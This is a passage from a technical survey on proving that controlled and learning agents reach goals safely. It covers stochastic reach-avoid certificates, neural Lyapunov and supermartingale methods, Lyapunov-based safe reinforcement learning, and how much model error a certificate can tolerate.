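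The assumption about paths is essential because an agent that never moves meets all four conditions with $v = 1$ at every safe state but never arrives. Xue also gives a version without the assumption, which replaces the second condition with $v(x) \le \gamma\,\mathbb E[v(g(x,w))]$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For the agent that never moves, this condition forces $v \le 0$. A suitable $\gamma$ and $v$ exist whenever the true success probability is strictly above $p$.

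Discounting counts an arrival at step $t$ as only $\gamma^t$ of a success, which lowers the success probability that can be proved. For the walk from 3, the true probability is 0.958, and the highest provable value is 0.395 with $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.852 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.946 with $\gamma = 0.999$.

Gaussian noise in a bounded safe region satisfies the assumption, because a large enough disturbance eventually pushes the state out. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, point out that the chance of staying in the region forever is then zero, even if the agent is likely to reach the goal first. Methods that separately prove arrival and safety for all time therefore fail on such a system, and a certificate for it must require safety only until arrival. Žikelić and colleagues assume that the next state always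 lies in a closed and bounded state space, which excludes Gaussian noise.

The 2024 theorem for $\gamma < 1$ covers one starting state at a time. In August 2026, Xue and Luke Ong extended it to closed and bounded sets of starting states, but their $v$ could have jumps, which makes it hard to compute. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) shows that a polynomial is enough if the success probability is strictly above $p$ from every starting state and the noise spreads out the next state enough that no region of tiny volume receives much of the probability. For polynomial dynamics, a sum-of-squares search then succeeds at some finite degree.

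This result is stronger than the one for systems without noise, where some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. It is easier to prove because the domain is bounded and the goal is a region, so the polynomial doesn't have to track the motion all the way into a single point. The theorem gives no bound on the degree needed. In the first of Xue's two examples, with $\gamma = 0.9$, no polynomial of degree up to 20 could prove even 0.70. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, a polynomial of degree 10 proved 0.80 and one of degree 16 proved 0.83.

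### Certificates that change with time

A policy's chance of success can depend on how many steps remain. Starting from 3, the walk reaches 0 within three steps with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$ and within five with probability 0.372. A single function of the state has to cover all deadlines at once. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) instead uses a separate polynomial $R(x, i)$ for each number $i$ of remaining steps.

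Without approximation, $R(x, 0)$ would be 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere, and $R(x, i)$ at a safe state outside the goal would be the average of $R(\cdot, i-1)$ over the next state. Polynomials can't jump from 0 to 1, so the method lets each $R$ exceed these values by small amounts and subtracts the total from the final bound. A sum-of-squares program finds the polynomials and these amounts together. In the worst case, this takes $(H+1)^3$ times as much computation as finding a single polynomial, where $H$ is the number of steps.

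The extra polynomials can have a much lower degree than a single polynomial. One test system, a two-variable contraction map, rotates the state, shrinks it towards the origin and adds Gaussian noise. Polynomials of degree 10 took 58 seconds and proved a success chance of 0.95 within 20 steps. A single polynomial of degree 24 took 71 seconds and proved a chance of 0.89 with no deadline.

The published conditions for the single-polynomial result don't force the agent to make progress, so an agent that never moves satisfies them with a claimed success chance of 100%. The bound with no deadline is valid on the contraction map because Gaussian noise drives every path out of the bounded region, as Xue's theorem requires. Even when every path leaves, the paper's single-polynomial bounds for a fixed number of steps don't follow.

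The table compares proved success probabilities with the results of simulation, using only the time-varying results from Mazouz and colleagues.

| System | Source | State variables | Steps allowed | Proved | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First polynomial example | Xue | 2 | No limit | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Second polynomial example | Xue | 2 | No limit | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Contraction map | Mazouz and colleagues | 2 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
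| Linearised aircraft | Mazouz and colleagues | 3 | 30 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two room temperatures | Mazouz and colleagues | 2 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Three room temperatures | Mazouz and colleagues | 3 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The gaps are small, but the systems are also small, and the one in the last row took 1.7 hours. The proofs also depend on the solver's numerical accuracy. Simulation can't replace the proof because its estimates have sampling error, but it shows how much a tighter certificate could gain.

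### Neural certificates for random systems

Žikelić and colleagues use counterexample-guided training for both the policy and $V$. Checking that $V$ decreases on average is harder than checking that it decreases when there is no noise, because nobody can write down the exact average of a neural network over a distribution. The verifier splits the noise into intervals, bounds $V$ at the next state for each interval, and weights each bound by the interval's probability.

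It does this only at the points of a grid, chosen so that every state is within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point. To cover the states in between, it requires an average decrease of more than $\tau K$ at each point, with

$$K = L_V\bigl(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\bigr).$$

Here $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ bound how fast $V$, the dynamics and the policy can change. Moving the state by $\tau$ changes $V(x)$ by at most $L_V\tau$ and $V$ at the next state by at most $L_VL_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$. If $L_V = 2$, $L_f = 1$ and $L_\pi = 3$, then $K = 10$, and a spacing of 0.01 requires a decrease of more than 0.1. The training loss penalises steep networks because they require a finer grid.

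The method proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a two-variable linear system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a task with two obstacles. For comparison, the researchers trained a function only to prove arrival, then checked how high it was on the unsafe set. This gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third. Training that ignores the unsafe states does nothing to make the function high there.

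They also started from policies trained only briefly with reinforcement learning. With the policy fixed, they found no certificate on any task. Training the policy along with $V$ gave 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum.

In continuous time, the noise adds a term to the decrease condition. For one variable with $dx = f\,dt + s\,dW$, where $W$ is a continuous random fluctuation called Brownian motion, $V$ changes on average at the rate

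$$fV' + \tfrac12 s^2V''.$$

The second term is positive wherever $V$ curves upwards, because a random step that raises $V$ adds more than an equal step the other way removes. If $f = -x$ and $V = x^2$, constant noise $s$ makes the average rate of change of $V$ equal to $-2x^2 + s^2$, which is positive when $|x| < s/\sqrt2$. The state can't settle at 0, so the goal has to contain that interval. If the noise is proportional to the state, $sx$, the rate is $(s^2-2)x^2$, and $V$ falls on average everywhere outside 0 if $s^2 < 2$.

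In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) aim to prove that the agent reaches the goal and then stays there, assuming that the noise vanishes at a resting point inside the goal. If $V \le \alpha$ at every start and $V \ge \beta$ at every unsafe state, the agent arrives safely with probability at least $1 - \alpha/\beta$. Inside the goal, it stays with probability at least $1 - \alpha_S/\beta_S$, where $\alpha_S < \beta_S$ are two lower levels of $V$.

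The published conditions aren't quite enough to guarantee the stated probability of staying where $V \le \beta_S$ forever, because they don't restrict how $V$ changes below $\alpha_S$. For $dx = (x - x^3)\,dt + x\,dW$ and $V = x^2$, the average rate of change of $V$ is at most $-2$ whenever $V \ge 2$. With $\alpha_S = 2$ and $\beta_S = 20$, the theorem would give at least a 90% chance of remaining where $V \le 20$. But the motion near 0 is outwards, so $V$ keeps returning to 2, with another chance of reaching 20 each time. From any start except 0, it eventually reaches 20 with probability 1. Requiring that $V$ never rises on average anywhere below $\beta_S$ fixes this, but it also requires the noise to vanish at the resting point.

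Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, do without a separate verifier. As in the certified training of Shi and colleagues, the loss uses bounds on the violations over small cells of the state space, so the certificate holds at every state once the loss reaches zero. The program merges cells to limit their number. ReLU networks don't work here because the noise term needs second derivatives. The method handles up to five state variables and can also train the policy.

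For systems with at least ten variables, the researchers train only the last layer of the network, using random samples of states. $V$ and its average rate of change are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can find the weights. This shows, with high confidence, that the conditions hold except on a small fraction of the state space. It doesn't prove that the agent will arrive, because an agent can get stuck in a very small region, as in the earlier example of a spike in the policy.

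### What a probability of success covers

The $p$ in these theorems is a probability over the disturbances, for a fixed policy and any allowed starting state. It differs from the confidence in Kong and colleagues' sampling method, which is the probability that the random training samples were good enough. $p$ also depends on the assumed noise distribution, which is discussed in a later section.

For a single run, $p$ describes the prospects at the start, but the current state gives better information once the run is under way. If the walk has drifted from 3 up to 8, its chance of failure is 43% and the bound from $1.4^x$ is 51%, so the initial 9.5% bound is no longer valid for that run. Someone who can still intervene could compute $V(x)/\lambda$ at each step and stop the agent when that value gets too high. The certificate also treats every unsafe state alike, so it doesn't indicate how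 bad a failure would be.

The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of runs. If the walk starts from 3 ten times with independent disturbances, the certificate guarantees only a $0.905^{10}$, or 37%, chance that all ten runs succeed. The true figure is 65%. If one disturbance can affect several runs, such as a storm that hits a whole fleet of drones, multiplying the probabilities is no longer valid. Adding the failure bounds is still valid, but it guarantees only a 5% chance that all ten succeed. For a 99% chance that 1,000 independent runs all succeed, each run can have at most about a 0.001% chance of failing, which is a thousandth of the smallest failure bound in the table of proved and simulated results.

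## Using Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward or penalty at each step, and adjusts its policy to improve the total. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches a goal set, either during training or afterwards. Researchers have therefore added Lyapunov functions to it in several ways, though only some of these methods prove that the agent reaches the set. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, sort the methods by the function's role. The function can shape the reward, serve as the critic (the part of the learner that estimates future rewards or penalties), add a term to the training loss, restrict or filter the agent's actions, or be checked by a verifier.

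### Value functions as certificates

Most reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate something that resembles a Lyapunov function. The value function $J(x)$, also known as the cost-to-go, is the total cost the agent will pay from state $x$ under its policy $\pi$. If a step costs $\ell(x,u)$ and leads to $x'$, then

$$J(x) = \ell(x,\pi(x)) + J(x').$$

Like the sums of future distances and costs in earlier sections, $J$ falls at each step by that step's cost, so it satisfies the decrease condition if it is finite and every state outside the goal has a positive cost. The policy need not be optimal. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the value function of any deterministic policy is a Lyapunov function, under certain conditions on the cost and the value function.

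Most algorithms, however, discount the future by multiplying a cost $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This has advantages. According to *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026), discounting shrinks errors and makes the value function smoother. But the relation becomes $J(x) = \ell(x,\pi(x)) + \gamma J(x')$, which guarantees only that $\gamma J(x') < J(x)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $J$ could still rise by up to 11% per step. Rearranging the relation shows that $J$ falls exactly when

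$$\ell(x,\pi(x)) > (1-\gamma)J(x).$$

*Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) gives a similar condition for random systems in continuous time. If the running cost exceeds the discounted value by a large enough margin, the value function falls on average wherever it is large.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, discuss a one-variable example, $x' = 2x + u$ with cost $x^2 + u^2$. Without control, the state doubles at every step. To find the optimal policy, suppose $J = Px^2$ and choose $u$ to minimise $x^2 + u^2 + \gamma P(2x+u)^2$. The next state is then $2x/(1+\gamma P)$, and substituting the best action back into the formula for $J$ gives

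$$\gamma P^2 + (1-5\gamma)P - 1 = 0.$$

| Discount $\gamma$ | $P$ | Optimal action | Next state | Next $J$ divided by current $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.236 | $-0.618x$ | $1.382x$ | 1.910 |
| 1/3 | 3 | $-x$ | $x$ | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4.156 | $-1.578x$ | $0.422x$ | 0.178 |
| 1 | 4.236 | $-1.618x$ | $0.382x$ | 0.146 |

At $\gamma = 0.2$, the optimal policy takes the agent about 25 times farther from the goal in ten steps. The discounted total stays finite because the squared state grows by a factor of 1.91 per step while its weight shrinks by a factor of five. A stronger action would increase the immediate penalty, and most of the resulting reduction in later penalties would be heavily discounted. Training longer wouldn't help because this policy is already optimal for the stated objective. The optimal policy makes the state converge only if $\gamma > 1/3$.

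With one variable, $J$ falls whenever the state moves closer to zero, so $J$ is a valid certificate for every $\gamma$ above 1/3. With more variables, $J$ can rise even though the policy is stable. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-variable linear system in which the optimal policy is stable for every $\gamma$ above 0.12, but $J$ falls at every state only when $\gamma$ is at least 0.97. The policy is unstable for $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.12 but stable below 0.02, because the system converges without any control and the policy barely affects it at very low $\gamma$. Looking further ahead can therefore make a stable system unstable. The paper proves that some quadratic correction turns $J$ into a Lyapunov function exactly when the policy is stable.

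Long and colleagues also add a correction to $J$, and they relax the decrease condition. The corrected function $V$ must exceed a weighted average of its values over the next $M$ steps, with weights that average at least 1. $V$ can therefore rise temporarily, but it must fall below its current value within $M$ steps. In the one-variable example, an older one-step method can prove stability only for $\gamma > 0.809$. Looking two steps ahead lowers this bound to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to the true threshold of 1/3.

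They then trained a neural network to supply the correction for policies that standard algorithms had trained to swing up a pendulum and a cart-pole. The relaxed condition held at all 10,000 sampled test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart-pole. If the states were sampled at random, a million successes imply with 95% confidence that violations make up less than about 0.0003% of the sampled region, which is strong evidence but not proof that the condition holds throughout it.

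Long and colleagues instead trained the policy and $V$ together, with fixed weights, which let the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier check every state. When they looked three steps ahead instead of one, the certified region grew from 42.9 to 89.6 for a pendulum, but only from 21.8 to 23.9 for a path-tracking vehicle. The agent can temporarily leave the certified sublevel set, so the verifier must also prove that the intermediate states stay in the checked box.

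### Reward shaping

Designers often have a rough measure of progress, such as distance to the goal, and want to use it to speed up learning. A simple bonus for moving closer can backfire. If moving away carries no penalty, the agent can earn more by going in circles than by arriving. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this with potential-based shaping. In terms of costs, the designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and adds $\gamma\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$ to the cost of each step. Over a whole path, the discounted additions cancel in pairs:

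$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(x_0),$$

provided that $\gamma^t\Phi(x_t)$ tends to zero. The total depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes the cost of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

Shaping helps because the agent gets feedback sooner. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 per step until it finds a dock 20 metres away. Until it first reaches the dock by chance, every action looks equally bad. If $\Phi$ is the distance to the dock and there is no discounting, each metre of progress immediately lowers the cost by 1. If $\Phi$ were the optimal cost-to-go, the best action in each state would have a shaped cost of zero and every worse action a positive one, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead.

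Shaping doesn't prove that the agent will reach the goal, because $\Phi$ doesn't have to fall along the agent's path. Shaping also can't repair a bad objective. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\Phi = x^2$, the optimal policy in the one-variable example still multiplies the state by 1.38. With discounting, the shaping term can be negative even when the state doesn't change. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that stands still 20 metres from the dock gets $0.9 \times 20 - 20 = -2$ at every step, which looks like progress.

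### Offering only actions that make progress

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restrict an agent's choices so that it is guaranteed to reach the goal set. A designer who knows a suitable function $L$ writes several control laws, each of which lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$ in every decision period until the agent enters the goal set. The agent learns only when to use each law. By the same argument as for a ranking function, it reaches the goal set within $L(x_0)/\Delta$ periods, rounded up. This guarantee does not depend on how the agent chooses among the laws, so it also holds on the first trial and during random exploration.

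Their main test used a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it up. With $\theta$ the angle from upright, the pendulum's energy is $E = 1 + \cos\theta + \tfrac12\dot\theta^2$, which is 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. From any state with $E = 2$, the pendulum drifts to the upright position with the motor off, so the designer can use $L = 2 - E$ as the Lyapunov function. Energy changes at the rate $\dot\theta u$, where $u$ is the motor's torque, so pushing in the direction of motion lowers $L$. Once per second, the agent chooses between two control laws that push in that direction, one with full torque and one with half. Both reduce the torque near positions where it would balance gravity and the pendulum could stall.

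The researchers compared this agent with three others that had fewer restrictions. They ran each agent 25 times for 20,000 learning trials. After every learning trial, they ran a test trial without exploration. They stopped any trial that reached 900 steps.

| Available actions | First ten test trials that reached the goal | Mean time in first ten test trials | Mean time in last 1,000 test trials |
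|---|---|---|---|
| Only laws that lower $L$ | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| Laws that lower $L$, and constant torques | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torques, with the motor off once $E = 2$ | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torques and a balancing law | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

Only the first agent reached the goal in every trial, but it ended up the slowest. A pendulum barely moves near the top of a swing, so it gains little energy there. The faster policies push against the motion at that point to turn the pendulum around sooner. This briefly raises $L$, so the first agent couldn't use those policies.

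The second agent was guaranteed to reach the goal only in learning trials, where it explored by taking a random action one time in ten. Half of the available actions lower $L$, so each step had at least a 5% chance of lowering it. Since $L$ never exceeds 2, a long enough run of steps that lower $L$ always reaches the goal, and such a run eventually occurs with probability 1. Test trials had no random actions, and some timed out.

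This approach requires a known $L$ and control laws that provably lower it. Perkins and Barto give a method for making more such laws from an existing one, and apply it to a robot arm. The arm follows any proposed law while that law lowers $L$ fast enough, and otherwise switches to one already known to lower $L$.

### Exploring inside a certified region

If nobody knows the dynamics well enough to write such laws, the agent has to try actions with uncertain results. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) confine these experiments to a region from which the agent can provably return. They start with a rough model, a candidate $V$ and a policy that works near the goal. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, learns how the real system differs from the rough model.

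If the predicted next state is $\mu$ and its uncertainty is $\sigma$, then with high probability the next value of $V$ is at most

$$V(\mu) + L_V\beta\sigma,$$

where $L_V$ bounds how fast $V$ changes and $\beta$ sets the confidence level. Suppose $V$ is now 1 and $V(\mu)$ is 0.8. If $L_V\beta\sigma$ is 0.3, the bound is 1.1 and $V$ might rise. After measurements nearby have reduced the uncertainty term to 0.1, the bound is 0.9 and $V$ must fall. The program checks this on a grid of states with an extra margin, as in the method of Žikelić and colleagues. It repeats four steps:

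1. Adjust the policy to lower the estimated cost, with a penalty where $V$ might not fall.
2. Find the largest sublevel set in which $V$ provably falls under the new policy.
3. Among the actions that provably keep the agent in this set, choose the state and action with the most uncertain result. Drive there under the current policy and try the action.
4. Add the measurement to the model.

An exploratory action only has to lead to a state inside the certified set, even if it doesn't lower $V$, because the current policy reaches the goal from any state in that set.

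The main theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified set lies inside the true region of attraction and no experiment takes the agent out of that region. With enough data, the agent can also explore everything that a learner could show to be safe if it knew the value of $V$ at the next state almost exactly. The proof requires known limits on how fast the dynamics can change and on the size of the model error.

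In the experiment, a simulated pendulum had to be balanced upright using a model that underestimated its mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably, and the pendulum had never fallen. But the theorem's cautious confidence level would have made learning slow, so the researchers set $\beta = 2$. The experiment therefore lacks the theorem's guarantee, because the confidence applies to each state separately rather than to all of them at once. If each of 1,000 grid points had a 5% chance of a wrong bound, 50 bounds would be wrong on average.

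Berkenkamp and colleagues used a discounted cost-to-go as $V$, although their argument that value functions are Lyapunov functions holds only without discounting. The method is still valid because the program separately checks that $V$ decreases. If $V$ rose somewhere, the certified region would only be smaller.

### Bounding total cost

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018), the function measures a remaining safety budget instead of progress toward a goal. The agent minimises one cost while keeping the expected total of another cost, $d(x) \ge 0$, within a budget $d_0$. For example, $d$ might be 1 whenever a robot drives over an obstacle. The method starts from a baseline policy that meets the budget and builds a function $L \ge 0$ that is zero when the trial ends and at most $d_0$ at the starting state $x_0$. A new policy $\pi$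 must then satisfy a local constraint at every state:

$$d(x) + \sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,L(x') \le L(x).$$

Here $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability of taking action $a$, and $P(x'\mid x,a)$ is the probability that it leads to $x'$. The constraint requires the cost paid now, plus the average budget left at the next state, to fit within the current budget. Applying it repeatedly gives

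$$L(x_0) \ge d(x_0) + \mathbb E[L(x_1)] \ge d(x_0) + \mathbb E[d(x_1)] + \mathbb E[L(x_2)] \ge \dots$$

Since $L$ is zero at the end, the expected total of $d$ is at most $L(x_0)$, and therefore at most $d_0$.

The simplest choice of $L$ is the baseline's expected future safety cost, but this doesn't let the agent use the rest of the budget. Chow and colleagues spread the unused part over the path. If the budget is 5 and the baseline hits 2 obstacles on average in 30 steps, each step gets an extra allowance of $(5-2)/30 = 0.1$. When the agent finds a better policy that satisfies the constraint, that policy becomes the new baseline and the program recomputes $L$. Because the new baseline is also within budget, the same argument applies to the next policy. Each policy is therefore within budget and performs at least as well as the last, although the sequence may stop short of the best policy.

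The constraint doesn't prove that the agent will reach the goal. An agent that stands still in a state where $d = 0$ satisfies it forever, and the theory assumes that every trial ends in bounded time. If $d$ were at least some $\varepsilon > 0$ at every state outside the goal, the constraint would become the Foster–Lyapunov drift condition and would bound the expected time to reach the goal. The budget limits only the average over trials, so a policy that hits 50 obstacles in one trial out of ten and none in the others meets a budget of 5.

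The experiments used a 25-by-25 grid in which 5% of moves went in a random direction. With known transition probabilities, repeated policy improvement stayed within budget and performed well at every obstacle density tested. The usual alternative, which adds the safety cost to the objective with an adjustable weight, began to exceed the budget as obstacles became more common.

The researchers then replaced the exact calculations with neural networks and, to make the task harder, started from random policies. Once these agents found a policy within budget, they stayed within budget for the rest of training. This result is experimental and isn't guaranteed by the proof, which requires a safe starting policy and exact values of $L$.

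### Training a critic to decrease

The newest methods often train a neural network $V$ alongside the policy and reward the policy for lowering $V$. In *MSACL* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), the learner has no model of the dynamics and works from recorded sequences of states. It trains $V$ to lie between one and two times the squared distance to the goal and to fall by 15% per step.

Early in training, the policy is poor and most sequences don't converge, so no good $V$ would fall along them. The program therefore labels each later state in a sequence by whether it is close enough to the goal. After $k$ steps, the distance must be at most $\sqrt2\,(0.85)^{k/2}$ times the initial distance, which is 94% after five steps and 63% after ten. If a state passes, the loss penalises $V$ for not falling enough. If it fails, the loss penalises $V$ for falling that much. $V$ thus learns to tell progress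 from failure, and the policy receives a bonus for

$$(0.85)^k V(x_t) - V(x_{t+k}),$$

which is positive when $V$ falls faster than required.

Zhang and colleagues compared MSACL with four other algorithms on six simulated tasks. They trained each algorithm five times, kept the run with the highest reward, and tested its policy from 100 starting states. On the hardest task, a drone following a moving target, MSACL was the only algorithm whose policy came within 0.01 of the target from all 100 starts. On another task, its policy came within 0.2 of the target from only 98 starts. If the starts were random, 100 successes out of 100 show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 97%, and testing only the best of five runs overstates how well a typical run performs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their neural certificates lack formal guarantees, so $V$ is still only a candidate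 Lyapunov function.

Osinenko (2026), in *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, comes closer to a proof by assuming that the equations are known. The critic $V(x,\theta)$ has parameters $\theta$ that change while the system runs, so $V$ changes at the rate

$$\dot V = \nabla_xV\cdot\dot x + \nabla_\theta V\cdot\dot\theta.$$

At each moment, the program chooses $\dot\theta$ so that $V$ falls at a required rate and $\theta$ stays within fixed limits. $V$ could fall because $\theta$ changed while the state got no closer to the goal. To keep this from continuing indefinitely, $V$ must stay above a fixed increasing function of the distance to the goal for every allowed $\theta$, so that $V$ can approach zero only if the state approaches the goal.

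The theorem guarantees convergence if a suitable $\dot\theta$ always exists and the resulting motion is well behaved. Osinenko shows that the first condition can fail. Take $\dot x = x + u$, $V = \theta x^2$ and $u = -2\theta x$, with $\theta$ between 0.1 and 1. At $\theta = 0.75$, the state moves toward zero and $\dot V = -0.75x^2$ with $\theta$ held fixed. At $\theta = 0.1$, the state moves away from zero and $\dot V = 0.16x^2 + \dot\theta x^2$. Since $\theta$ is at its lower limit, $\dot\theta$ can't be negative, so $V$ can't fall. Raising $\theta$ would strengthen the policy, but it would also raise $V$, which the method doesn't allow.

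On a simulated cart-pole, the controller passed the convergence and decrease checks from all 600 sampled starts. It used less computing time than a controller that repeatedly plans ahead, but it performed worse on the control objective and took longer to settle. A formal certificate covers only a region near the upright position.

### Proofs, samples and penalties

The table sorts the methods by the support they offer for arrival or, in the case of Chow and colleagues, for staying within budget.

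| Method | Kind of support | Main condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins and Barto, only descending actions | Proof for any learner | Someone must know $L$ and the dynamics |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Proof with probability at least $1-\delta$ | The experiment used a weaker confidence level |
| Chow and colleagues, known model | Proof of expected cost, not arrival | Safe starting policy |
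| Chow and colleagues, neural networks | Experiments | Approximation errors |
| Long and colleagues, policy and $V$ trained together | Formal proof over a region | Known equations and small networks |
| Long and colleagues, existing policies | Statistical, from sampled states | Small violating regions may remain |
| Osinenko | Conditional proof, plus sampled runs | A suitable parameter change must always exist |
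| Zhang and colleagues | Penalty in training, plus test runs | Nobody has verified $V$ |
| Potential-based shaping | None | The best policy may not reach the goal |

*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) seeks a statistical guarantee of stability from a finite number of samples. It also shows that REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for improving a policy from sampled paths, is a special case of its method in which the cost serves as the Lyapunov function. Ordinary REINFORCE doesn't check the conditions under which the resulting policy would be stable. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026) presents another penalty method.

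Kushwaha and Biron find that the field has moved decisively since 2017 from model-based to model-free methods. They list two open problems for Lyapunov methods: whether a certificate remains valid when a network only approximates it, and whether it remains valid in states unlike those in training. A verifier could prove that a penalty method has succeeded, but it needs equations for the dynamics, which a learner that works only from recorded data doesn't supply.

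## When the model is wrong or only partly known

A verifier needs equations, and one way to get them is to fit a model to recorded data. Li and colleagues note in their tutorial that the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier accepts a trained neural network as the dynamics. A successful check proves that $V$ falls under that network's dynamics. The real agent may have worn tyres, a heavier load or a quirk absent from the data, so its certificate has to allow for the difference.

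### How much error a certificate can absorb

Suppose each step of the model removes at least the fraction $\kappa$ of $V$, and the model's errors add at most $\bar w$ to the result. The real system then satisfies

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)V(x_t) + \bar w.$$

Applying this $t$ times gives

$$V(x_t) \le (1-\kappa)^t V(x_0) + \frac{\bar w}{\kappa}\bigl(1-(1-\kappa)^t\bigr).$$

As the contribution of the starting value shrinks, the bound approaches $\bar w/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\bar w = 0.5$, this limit is 5, where a step removes 0.5 and the error can add 0.5 back. If the goal is $V \le 1$, $\bar w$ can be at most 0.1, and it must be strictly smaller to guarantee that an agent starting outside the goal enters it in finite time. With $\bar w = 0.05$, an agent that starts at $V = 100$ enters the goal within 51 steps, compared with 44 for a perfect model.

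The errors also must not carry the agent out of the region where someone has checked $V$. If that region is $V \le c$, this requires $\bar w \le \kappa c$. With the same $\kappa$ and $\bar w = 0.5$, the region $V \le 4$ is too small, since a step from its edge can reach $V = 4.1$.

An engineer usually knows the error in the predicted state rather than the resulting error in $V$. If the real next state is always within $e$ of the prediction and $V$ changes by at most $L_V$ per unit of distance, then $\bar w = L_Ve$. A steeper $V$ therefore requires a more accurate model to keep $\bar w$ the same. This calculation uses only the maximum size of the error, whereas the earlier section on random disturbances required their distribution.

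Some model errors vanish at the goal. If such an error adds at most $qV$ to $V$ at each step, with $q < \kappa$, then $V$ still shrinks by at least the fraction $\kappa - q$ per step and tends to zero. A wrong friction coefficient can cause this kind of error because friction disappears when the agent is at rest, whereas a steady wind keeps pushing the agent even at the goal.

A constant error can make the agent settle reliably in the wrong place. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes a controller, based on a learned model, that makes all paths converge to one resting point. In the paper's coordinates, the distance between that point and the intended one is at most the model error divided by a feedback gain. *State-Feedback Control of Logistic-Based Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026) finds the same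 pattern in models of gene activity. Its final error bound is proportional to the disturbance divided by the sum of the natural decay rate and the feedback gain. If the decay rate is 1, adding a gain of 4 cuts the bound to a fifth. Limits on the size of actions restrict how far a designer can raise the gain.

### Input-to-state stability

Control theorists call the general property input-to-state stability, or ISS. A system has it if, for every start and every disturbance $w$,

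$$\|x_t\| \le \beta(\|x_0\|, t) + \gamma\bigl(\sup_s\|w_s\|\bigr).$$

Here $\beta$ decays to zero over time, and $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0) = 0$. The bound on $V$ above has the same two parts. *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility* (2026) states that the state converges to the goal if the disturbance vanishes, and otherwise ends up in a set whose size depends on the disturbance bound.

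Convergence of the undisturbed model doesn't guarantee input-to-state stability. Every path of $\dot x = -x + wx^2$ converges to zero when $w = 0$. With a constant $w = 0.1$, the state grows from any start above 10. At 11, for example, its rate is $-11 + 12.1 = 1.1$. A certificate for the undisturbed model doesn't rule out this growth, so the proof has to include $w$ in the decrease condition.

### Controllers built from measurements

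Measurements alone can't supply the error bound, because an unknown function could take any value between the measured states, so every method adds an assumption. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions and limitations of common methods. Gaussian processes need a prior and a noise model. Bayesian regression on a fixed list of functions becomes overconfident if the list is wrong. Model-free reinforcement learning has no explicit error model. The incremental-stability paper uses a Gaussian process, and its guarantee assumes a limit on how complicated the unknown function is.

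In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) assume that the true dynamics are a weighted sum of terms from a known list, such as $x_2$, $\sin x_1$ and $u$. They record states, actions and rates of change, then solve for the weights. If the data has no noise and the samples are varied enough, this gives the exact weights. They then train neural networks for the policy and $V$, and check both with the dReal solver.

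With noise, many sets of weights fit the data, and $V$ has to fall for all of them. The unknown part of $\dot V$ is at most $pq$. The factor $p$ combines the slope of $V$ with the assumed noise bound, and $q$ measures how strongly noise in the samples affects the prediction at the current state. Since $2pq \le \alpha p^2 + q^2/\alpha$ for any $\alpha > 0$, it is enough to prove that

$$2\dot V_{\text{fitted}} + \alpha p^2 + q^2/\alpha < 0.$$

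Training chooses $\alpha$ along with the networks.

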